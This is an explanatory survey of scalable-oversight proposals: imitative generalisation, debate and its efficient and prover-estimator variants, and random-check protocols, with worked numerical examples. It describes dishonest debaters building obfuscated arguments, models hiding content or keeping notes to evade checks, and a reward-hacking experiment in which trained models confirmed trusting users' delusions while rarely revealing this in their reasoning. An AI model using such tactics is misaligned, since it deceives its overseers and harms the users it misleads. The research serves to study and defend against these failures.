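log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The sum runs over all known cases, where x is a case and y is its correct answer. Prior(z) is the probability a person would assign to z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to y as the answer to x if they took z to be true. By Bayes' rule, the z with the highest score is the one a person would find most probable if they had time to study all the data. In practice, each person only has to consider one case at a time.

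*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the method with photos of dogs. The labellers know what dogs look like but can't tell the breeds apart. In the labelled photos every husky happens to be standing on snow, while in the new photos some are on grass. Here are two candidate explanations, with invented numbers for a set of 100 labelled photos and natural logarithms:

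| Explanation | Human prior | Log prior | Probability given to each correct label | Log-probability of 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 90% | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| Huskies are the dogs in photos with a white lower half | 1 in a billion | −20.7 | 99% | −1.0 | −21.7 |

Training only on the labels favors the snow rule, which fits them better. A network that learns this rule will fail to recognize huskies on grass. Adding the human prior reverses the ranking, because people find it absurd that a dog's breed should depend on the ground under it.

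With more data, however, the prior matters less, because it counts once while every photo adds to the other term. On these numbers, the snow rule overtakes the wolf description after about 145 photos. The search then has to find something better, perhaps a longer description that covers the ears, tail and eyes. If people gave that description a prior of one in a million, and it let them assign 98.5% probability to each correct label, it would score −28.9 on 1,000 photos, compared with −30.8 for the snow rule. A weak search is therefore a safety problem as well as an inefficiency, because an absurd explanation can score highest if the search never finds one that is both plausible and accurate.

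Barnes described to Filan an extreme case in which z is an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. This z would get all the known cases right, so only the human prior counts against it. But it would bring back the network's own way of generalising, which the method was meant to avoid.

### How people supply the scores

People would struggle to put a probability on a whole explanation, so Barnes has them judge which of two is more plausible. One network learns to predict these judgements, and another learns to predict how people would answer each question if they accepted a given explanation z. The search uses both networks to score candidates. As it reaches new kinds of explanation, people judge some of those too, and the networks are retrained. Once the search settles on a z, people use it to label a sample of the new cases, and a final network learns from that sample to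 label the rest.

Imitative generalisation scores the explanation z by the predictions people make with it, so an explanation unrelated to the answers scores badly. If a model were instead asked for both a prediction and an explanation, and penalised when the explanation sounded suspicious, it could predict in one way and explain in another.

The final network only has to handle cases of the same kind as those it trained on, which is what networks do best, but this only guarantees good answers on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined a network that trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions on average. It would have about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophe and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate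 remedy. The proposal was meant to get the ordinary answers right first, since testing for rare failures is little use to people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Why the search is hard

A few pages might be enough to describe dog breeds, but z might have to be far longer to compete with a large network trained on the same data. Christiano compared it to a full library of books and considered texts trillions of words long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 working years to read one trillion words.

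Human judgement takes a lot of time even when z is short. If there are a million known cases and a person needs one minute for each, scoring a single candidate takes about eight working years. The predictor networks are meant to save this time. They only need to be accurate for explanations close to the current one, which makes them easier to train, but people have to keep supplying new judgements as the search moves to new explanations.

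The search also gets little guidance on what to change. When a network trains, calculus gives a direction in which to adjust every weight. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so a search over text usually has to try an edit and see whether the score improves. Suppose z is a guide to 1,000 breeds and an edit corrects the entry for one of them. If all the breeds are equally common, a test on 100 random photos will include none of that breed about nine times out of ten, and the correction will appear to make no difference. A larger test would detect it but would take more work. Searches for much shorter texts face the same trade-off. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, write that existing methods for improving a model's instructions often trade the quality of the signal against the computation needed to produce it.

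Christiano suggested that people could guide the search by writing candidate explanations or edits for a model to imitate. Such a model typically turns a short numerical code into text, so the search could adjust the code in small steps instead of swapping words. For this to work, the model has to be fairly easy to train, and searching among its codes has to be easier than searching among neural networks. Christiano found both plausible. But a model that imitates people will mostly suggest the kinds of explanations people would think of, and a competitive z may need to go beyond them.

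### Letting a model stand in for the text

If z is too long to write down, a second model could produce any part of it on request. In the simplest version, the model returns word number i when asked. Christiano doubted that this would work for one long string of text. He preferred a tree, in which each description refers to slightly simpler ones, down to pieces a person can read directly. The model then only has to expand one description at a time.

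People would consult this enormous text through amplification or debate. For example, two models could argue about what to predict for a particular photo, assuming z is true, and quote the few relevant passages. To label a photo of a wolf-like dog, the judge would need only the entries for similar breeds.

This approach depends heavily on unproven methods. Amplification would train the model that produces z, and either amplification or debate would train the networks that score z. Both methods would have to produce a sensible prior as well as the correct answers usually required of them. Christiano called some of the steps open research problems and said that any one of them might be fatal to the approach.

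In return, debaters could draw on lessons from the data without going through it again. Barnes argued that debate alone could answer the same questions only if some of its branches were as large as the whole training set, which she considered a ridiculous amount of computing.

### Restricting the form of the explanation

The other option is to restrict the hypothesis class so that z stays in a form people can handle, such as a few pages of assumptions, trends and estimates. People could read all of it and judge whether it was plausible, but Christiano expected their predictions to be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on the data.

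Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes gave the example of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. She told Filan that writing out everything it has learned would be "horribly inefficient" and that people would have no idea what the text meant.

Barnes therefore considered a z made of a neural network with written notes on its parts. A note might label one neuron a dog-ear detector. The search would adjust the network and the notes together, and people would judge whether the combination made sense. If someone labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, the predictions on the known photos would be just as good. But a person could see that the detector responded without any sign of ears, tail or fur, and could give the combination a lower score.

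The notes could be much shorter than a full explanation because the network does some of the computation. Barnes asks the reader to imagine a blind person labelling the photos. With text alone, they would have to follow instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but with a labelled network they could check whether the detectors for floppy ears and fluffy fur had responded. However, people have to trust the notes, and nobody knows which notes would let them understand a very large network. With such notes, the proposal comes close to microscope AI, the idea of studying a trained network and using what it has learned without running it to make decisions.

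### Scoring a text whose parts interact

A person who can't read all of z might judge it one statement at a time, but combining those judgements is difficult. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that if z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the statements are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. Judging each statement separately can't distinguish these two situations.

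Judging pairs of statements is not enough either. When a fair four-sided die is rolled, any two of the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are both true with probability one quarter. All three are true with the same probability, because both cases require a roll of 1. If we replace the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3", every pair still has a probability of one quarter, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore quote the probabilities of pairs accurately and still mislead the judge about the probability that all the statements are true.

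People could judge z a few statements at a time if each statement depended on only a few others. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, gave a reason to doubt this condition in 2022. He imagined a model that turns a sentence about huskies into a sentence about ripe tomatoes through a series of small changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no natural place to cut the chain. Irving still hoped that judging small groups of statements might come close enough if researchers learned when this fails and left a margin for error.

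A commenter on Barnes's post had already raised a similar objection. Barnes replied that people would only have to say whether a change made the text more or less plausible, with AI assistance if necessary, rather than calculate the prior of the whole text. She added that she didn't know how serious the obstacle would be in practice. Her reply helps when an edit's effects are local. In the die example, though, replacing one statement makes the whole set impossible, and someone who saw only two statements at a time would not notice.

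The same commenter also objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple claims, which is why they need science. Barnes answered that science mostly supplies more data, and that scientists still use a prior when they prefer simple theories among the many that fit the data. If people with AI assistance came to think a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This answer is reasonable in theory, but it assumes people could tell whether the network's prior was better.

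### Whether the original problem returns

The method is meant to avoid trusting a network on unfamiliar cases. But in 2021 a commenter pointed out to Christiano that if people can only use z with the help of other networks, those networks might train on the old cases and then run on the new ones. Christiano replied that the helper networks should train on both sets of cases together, or separately on each, but never train on the old set and then run on the new one. This is possible because they learn from human judgements, which are available for new cases as well as old ones. The commenter found the overall argument compelling but not decisive.

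A model that produces z on request could also hide something in a part of z that nobody reads until the new cases arrive. Christiano proposed judging the plausibility of the whole text during training and rewarding the scoring system for finding unnecessary complications. This again depends on scoring a huge text well.

By then Christiano had moved away from the idea of a separate model that stands in for a vast text. He now thought z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it competes with, and would be roughly the same size. He attributed the change partly to work on the difficulties of debate, which the commenter took to mean obfuscated arguments. Irving also came to think z would probably end up as the network's weights. If so, the search over texts largely becomes the problem of understanding a trained network.

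*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that would remain even if the search worked perfectly. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and people want to know whether the diamond is still in the room. The z that best predicts the camera footage may describe the world in terms that don't correspond to "diamond" or "robber". For example, the most helpful z might be an instruction to run a certain physics simulation and trust the result. People could follow it to predict the next image without learning whether someone had stolen the diamond and put up a fake picture.

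Christiano and his co-authors then focused on getting a network to report the information it has, though they kept imitative generalisation as one step in a larger plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions imitative generalisation as one option if better human oversight isn't enough.

### Experiments with readable rules

Language models can now do some of the search themselves, at least for short texts. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), a model receives labelled examples from two classes and writes candidate rules in ordinary language. Each rule must be definite enough to classify any new example. This resembles the search for z on a very small scale. But the study is about how the model's own prior influences its rules, whereas Christiano wanted the prior to come from people.

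A closer parallel is *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), which improves a model's written instructions instead of its weights, so anything learned has to appear in the text. One language model attempts many tasks using the current instructions. Another is given the attempts and their scores and proposes revised instructions, and the procedure keeps the versions that score best.

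Biddulph and colleagues built flaws into the reward in three settings. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only when the users tended to trust AI. The search produced instructions to check whether a user consulted doctors or lawyers, debunk the suspicions of users who did, and confirm those of users who followed advice blindly. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned the same strategy, but in their written reasoning they very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust. When another language model removed the exploitative instructions, the flawed reward generally fell and performance on the intended task improved.

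In two of the three settings, no set of readable instructions achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning. Giving the search some examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Christiano and Barnes expected this trade-off between readability and performance from restricting z, and it appeared with instructions short enough for one person to check.

The experiment also ran into the problem of judging a text in pieces. In the setting with delusional users, the clean-up sometimes left in a line that recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID". The line contains no instruction to agree with anyone, but it still tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The clean-up reduced such behaviour but did not always eliminate it.

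A reader of Biddulph's post noted its similarity to imitative generalisation, on which they knew of no experiments. The resemblance is only partial. In the post, a language model follows the instructions, whereas Christiano wanted people to make the predictions. The score also does not include plausibility, because the instructions are inspected only after the search has finished. A fuller test would include human judgements of plausibility in the score, have people use the highest-scoring text on unfamiliar cases, and compare their answers with those of an ordinary network.

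Including plausibility in the score would probably matter more as searches become stronger. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, found that certain unintuitive sequences were more effective prompts than examples of the task. Biddulph and colleagues note that some search methods can steer a language model with strings that look random. Their own search never produced a completely unreadable prompt, which they attribute to having a language model write the proposals.

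Work on the annotated-network version of z has started with models that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic researchers described an add-on that makes a model describe in words what it learned in later training. With it, a model trained to act as a deceptive car mechanic reports that it plays down safety problems. The add-on achieved the best results so far on a test set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, and it became more accurate with larger models and more varied training. But describing an implanted behaviour takes a sentence or two, while a competitive z would have to convey most of what the network has learned.

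## Debate with proofs of efficiency: computation and human answers needed

Christiano expected people to consult a vast explanation by having two models argue about it and quote the few passages that mattered. This works only if a debate can be much shorter than the argument it settles. Irving and colleagues explained in 2018 why it can be. Full arguments are usually long because they branch, with several points behind each claim and several objections to each point. If every statement has ten possible replies, there are a million lines of argument six replies deep, and a debate follows only one of them.

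The rules are meant to let the judge decide from a single line of argument. The critic wins by refuting any one of the proposer's points, so it attacks the weakest. A debater who switches arguments loses. In the holiday example, a debater who defends Alaska and then suggests Hawaii has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues thought judges might need explicit instructions, because a judge may still believe a debater's emotionally moving argument after the same debater's duller one has proved misleading.

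### What a quick judge can decide

To see how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can solve only fairly easy problems. With a solution supplied by a model, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. A critic's reply lets it judge still harder problems, and so does each extra turn.

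If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. That can be very long, since even 100 bits of memory have 2^100 possible states.

The halving game used to settle the count of primes also works for a long simulation. To settle what state the simulation reaches after 2^30 steps (about a billion), the debaters halve the disputed stretch 30 times, and the judge checks the one remaining step. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play leads to the right answer. The halving game works only for simulations without randomness.

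### Debating about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see an image hidden from the judge. One names the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing a non-blank pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Debaters can't lie about a pixel's value, but they can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

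| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest side wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without commitment, the liar wins whenever the judge picks a wrong digit. In the last column, the judge only compares the two digits under debate, which helps the honest side. But the liar also plays a separate game with each of the nine wrong digits, and wins the image if it wins any of those games. Committing to a claim in advance made lying much harder, because the liar could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed.

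A search program, rather than a trained network, chose the moves by trying 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. An image with 150 non-blank pixels allows about 10^13 sequences of six, so the search was far from complete, but no search of long texts could come nearly as close. Successful lies were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest side could reveal only non-blank pixels and so couldn't make its best reply, which was to show the gap in the 5.

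### Limiting the honest side's work

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, an honest proposer would have needed about forty thousand years to compute its opening claim, while a liar can make up a number at once. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to remove this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the assumption permits debates that an honest language model could win only by brute-force search through all possible solutions.

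The protocols let the honest side win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work than either debater. In the simplest protocol, the proposer writes out every step of its work, the critic names one step that doesn't follow from the earlier steps it uses, and the judge checks that step. The critic can find such a step only if the proposer made a mistake, and there must be at least one if the conclusion is wrong.

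The table gives the amount of computation and the number of human answers needed, up to constant factors. T is the number of steps in the work, S is the memory it uses, l is the length of one human query, and K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in 2018 | Unlimited | Polynomial | Polynomial in T |
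| Halving, each question has a fixed answer | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| All steps written out, fixed answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| All steps written out, answers vary at random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the two versions with fixed answers, the log T factor in the debaters' time comes from keeping track of the position in the computation. In the halving version, the judge checks one snapshot of the memory for each of about log T rounds. When answers vary, the debaters need more samples per step for longer computations, so that none of their many estimates is far off.

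### One step out of 10,000

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the review took 10,000 steps and a person needed three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks.

In the debate, the proposer writes out all 10,000 steps and concludes that caffeine helps. The critic checks them and disputes step 6,214, where the proposer excluded a study for not assigning students at random. That step depends only on the exclusion rule and a paragraph about the study's methods. The judge takes three minutes to read both, find that a coin toss decided which students got caffeine, and rule for the critic. The critic has to name the step where the error first occurs, because every later step may follow correctly from the wrong exclusion.

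For a training run with 1,000 such reviews, people would spend 50 hours on the debates instead of 500,000 hours on full checks. But the judge's ruling is evidence about the whole review only if the critic has looked for the worst step. The learning theory of debate addresses the separate question of whether training produces such a critic. Once the models are in use, the debate still runs but nobody judges it, and users trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objects.

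*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. For a calculation with s elementary logic operations, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. The critic's message naming an operation takes log₂(s) bits, and the proposer's result for that operation and its two inputs take one bit each. With 10,000 operations, this comes to 17 bits. The same method works on the judge's own calculation, so everything that debate can decide efficiently can be decided with a number of bits that grows only logarithmically.

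They put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20 for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem. That is closer to the minimum, because a judge needs about 20 bits for any answer that depends on the whole input. If the judge's calculation took 10^12 operations, the formula would give 43 bits, which is still very few. However, these debaters again have unlimited computing power, and reading a bit is much easier than deciding whether a study is sound.

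### When people give different answers

People judging whether a study has a serious flaw will disagree, so the random version of the protocol has the proposer state, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. Suppose the proposer states 75%. Each debater then supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the protocol combines the two to choose whether the analysis continues with a yes or a no, so neither side can steer the result. If the critic disputes the 75%, the judge asks many people the question and compares their answers with that figure.

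A proposer could still shift thousands of probabilities by amounts too small to detect and so change the conclusion. To exclude this, the theorem assumes a stability condition, known as a Lipschitz condition:

change in P(analysis concludes yes) < K × largest change in P(a person says yes to any one question).

Suppose the analysis gives yes when most of 10,000 independent answers are yes, and each is yes with probability 70%. Small changes in that probability hardly affect the result, and K is about 5. Now suppose a contract passes only if all 10,000 of its clauses pass, and each clause passes with probability 99.999%. The contract passes about 90% of the time. If each clause's probability falls to 99.99%, the contract passes only 37% of the time, so K is at least 5,900. Since the number of human queries grows with K², the theorem guarantees a saving only when K is well below the square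 root of T, which is 100 in both examples.

Under this condition the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and a majority vote over repeated debates can raise that figure. The number of human queries doesn't grow with the length of the analysis, but even with K = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, because it has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. For the caffeine review, asking people all 10,000 questions once would take far fewer answers and give the right conclusion at least two times in three. The honest proposer also has to simulate about 60 million human answers for each step.

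Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean with different constants, and a tighter analysis could probably lower the numbers. The theorem is better evidence about how the required computation and number of human answers grow than about how large they would be for a debate today.

### What the theorems take for granted

The efficient protocols apply only to work that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Someone must be able to write down a correct procedure whose every step a person could judge. Barnes doubted that any such text for what AlphaFold has learned about proteins would mean anything to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can handle work that has no checkable record of manageable length while keeping the honest side's task feasible. An honest critic that can't redo the work may detect that an answer is wrong without being able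 to locate the flaw. Prover–estimator debate addresses this problem.

In another version of the theorem, the proposer, rather than a person, writes the plan for answering the caffeine question, justifies it and carries it out, and the critic may attack any part. But this theorem assumes that the honest side starts with a good plan, and it counts only the work that follows. It leaves out the work of finding that plan among 10^5000 possible texts, which is the search problem that debate was supposed to help with.

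Each step also has to make sense to someone who sees only the few lines it depends on. This is plausible for a rule about random assignment, but less so for a claim that a report is balanced. Judges in Ought's film-review experiment misjudged much simpler claims because short quotes had lost their context.

The strongest assumption is that people answer correctly. The random version allows them to disagree, but it treats the spread of their answers as the truth. If 60% of people misunderstand a statistical method, the honest debater has to predict their misunderstanding. Even occasional mistakes matter when a debate needs only one check, because the debaters choose which step the judge checks. If people reliably misjudge 1% of steps, the caffeine review contains about 100 sound steps that a dishonest critic could successfully dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list wrong answers of this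 kind as an open problem.

### Replacing the critic with random checks

Debate also needs one side to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may be unrealistic, and that the assumption that both models are equally capable may be too. They instead use one model and check some of its claims at random.

In the protocol that needs the fewest human judgements, the model first works out how people would answer each of the 10,000 questions. It then sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list of answers, so that it cannot change one later. Next, it proves cryptographically that its conclusion follows from the list. Finally, the judge picks entries at random and asks people those questions.

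This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers are wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than that share of false answers. With ε = 1%, the protocol checks 200 answers, and if the conclusion is false, the sample includes a false answer at least 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being correct means little.

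Chen and colleagues' example of a long legal contract shows the difficulty. If one clause in 10,000 is bad, 200 random checks will miss it 98% of the time. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which helps with careless answers but doesn't make the judge more likely to check the bad clause. A critic that has read the contract can point the judge to that clause. No protocol with a single model can avoid the search problem in general. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that when a conclusion depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all. They also give a protocol that needs only one query, but it requires the source of the answers to behave like a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for human judgement.

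*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also needs about 1/ε queries for robust tasks, but uses no cryptography. The judge saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The model can't adjust an answer to fit the others because restoring the state erases them. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. Guan and colleagues see a risk in basing oversight on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a prominent one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the difficulty of logic problems, with a proof checked in Lean (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Neither the rewinding result nor the debate theorems above depend on the hypothesis.

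One test reused the design of the 2018 digit judge. The task was to decide whether the network classified most of a large set of six-pixel views of an image as a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the checker's median number of calls to the network stayed between 74 and 80. On the largest sets, producing the proof took about 60 times as long as counting the votes. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images with robust results. They acknowledge that the checker could have estimated such a simple vote without a proof by sampling about as many views. The method should be more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they did not test this.

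### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption that people carry out every check correctly. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser picks a requirement at random (for example, that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap), asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares the times with the original records. The review ends if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and the organiser accepts it once there is enough.

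Suppose a correct check exposes a false claim with probability p, and the person carries out each check correctly with probability c. A false claim then survives k checks with probability at most (1 − cp)^k. If the model always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim survives with probability at least c^k. More checks therefore protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake.

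If a person is right 95% of the time and each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, five checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a true claim passes at least 77% of the time. But if a schedule has 20 requirements and violates only one, a random check has a 5% chance of picking the violated one. The organiser then needs 62 checks to keep the risk below 5%, and a schedule that meets every requirement is guaranteed only a 4% chance of passing. Checking all 20 requirements once would keep the risk at 5% and raise that guaranteed chance to 36%. Random checks are worthwhile only when each has a good chance of exposing an error, or when the full list is too long to check.

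Whoever uses the method has to know p and c in advance. For the schedule, p follows from the number of requirements, but c depends on the person's expertise, effort and fatigue. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure c, because their simulations used a second language model instead of a person. On two sets of difficult exam questions, the answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

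## Prover–estimator debate and the problem of hidden flaws

Doubly-efficient debate makes the proposer write out all of its work. The original hope for debate was that debaters would write out only the disputed part of an argument, however long the rest was. For this to work, the critic has to know which part to dispute, and tests with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 suggested that an honest critic often doesn't.

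### The tests with human debaters

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests in which people who understood physics stood in for powerful AI systems. Two of them debated a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, one defending the right answer honestly and the other defending a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The judge knew less physics than the debaters. The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. The researchers preferred this demanding target to a statistical comparison with a baseline because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage.

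Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. When asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density, one of them asked what that meant and then posed a different question. The team therefore made the rules stricter. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round covered only one disputed claim, and the judge's decision on the last round settled the whole debate.

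Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. "The iceberg's displacement" can refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it, and a dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the point under attack. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier stage of the debate. The copy has no information about which claim came under attack later, so it can't adjust its answer, and the debater can show the judge any contradiction. Language models are easy to copy, but human debaters had to imitate copying by going back to the earlier round and replaying the debate from there.

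These rules did not stop another dishonest tactic, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a fatal error, and neither side knows where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They gave examples but no success rate, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

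### One false part in a thousand

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true. If the judge picks one at random, it will almost certainly be true.

Now suppose an honest debater defends a true claim with 1,000 true subclaims, and the opponent insists that one of them is false but can't say which. The judge hears the same exchange as before. If the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely and checks 100 subclaims without finding an error, the probability that the argument is sound rises only to 53%. Reaching 90% takes 889 checks, or about 44 hours at three minutes each.

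The flaw is easy to check but hard to find. If 1,000 subclaims are split into ten groups, each with ten smaller groups of ten, a critic who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it in three moves, but one who has to guess will reach it on average once in 1,000 debates.

The judge also has to be unusually accurate. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem with honest arguments about physics. Two of these had around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any statement at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

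A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is trivially true. If A is true, the second assertion is false. So exactly one of them is false, and the critic can identify it only by finding out whether A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each is equally likely to be the one that is false. In a physics debate, the debater would choose subclaims that sound like what an honest expert might say.

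Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that the number RSA-2048 has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. They didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them. But in physics, the honest debater may have only an intuition from experience, which is much harder to justify to a judge.

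### Why amplification has the same problem

Barnes said on AXRP that debate is closely related to amplification, which also relies on an implicit tree of questions and answers. Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but the person may still split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. In reply to a comment on *Debate update*, Barnes called this amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument.

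In the example with 1,000 subclaims, a model that says "true" to all of them is right 99.9% of the time, but the person who combines its answers accepts a false claim. A good split of a true claim would produce the same 1,000 answers, and the person might have to unpack the whole tree to tell the true claim from the false one. More training on the subquestions can raise the model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and only if the model finds the flaw.

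Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust arguments that are either short enough for a random search to find any flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless many of their parts are false. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. This was one reason they were interested in learning the prior.

### How prover–estimator debate works

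Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The proposer, called the prover, decides where the debate goes next. It runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
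2. The prover splits the claim into parts and says whether the estimator's latest probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false parts.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which parts count as true for scoring. The score compares the resulting verdict on the claim with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it named and loses if it is in the other direction.
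5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the new claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator that lies early gains less from the lie than it loses if it is caught at the end. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

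In the earlier example of a false claim with 1,000 subclaims in groups of ten, the estimator says that the claim is certainly false and gives each of the ten main groups a 10% chance of containing the flaw. The prover picks a group, and the estimator gives each smaller group in it a 1% chance. The prover then picks a smaller group, and the estimator gives each subclaim in it a 0.1% chance. Finally, a person checks one subclaim that the estimator rated 99.9% likely to be true. If the prover said this rating was too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" or "about right" also earns nothing on average.

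The estimator has to rate combinations because the parts depend on each other. If it gave each of the ten main groups a separate 90% probability of being sound, multiplying these would give a 35% chance that all ten are sound, even though both debaters know that one isn't.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares the problem of hidden flaws to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its writer may not know where they are. In ordinary debate, a critic who can't point to a bug loses. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can assign low probabilities to the claims that the code works. If the prover can't locate the bugs either, it has no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is wrong. To win, the prover has to produce code with good evidence that it works, such as a wide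 range of tests.

### What the theorem requires

The guarantee for an honest prover depends on two conditions. One is provability, meaning the prover can correctly answer the original question and every subquestion it is split into. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where a model knows the answer but can't answer the smaller questions that would justify it to a person.

Stability means that small errors about the parts can't cause a large error about the whole. Suppose the estimator's answer for each part is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is stable with parameter ρ if, however those errors coincide,

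P(the verdict on the whole claim is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

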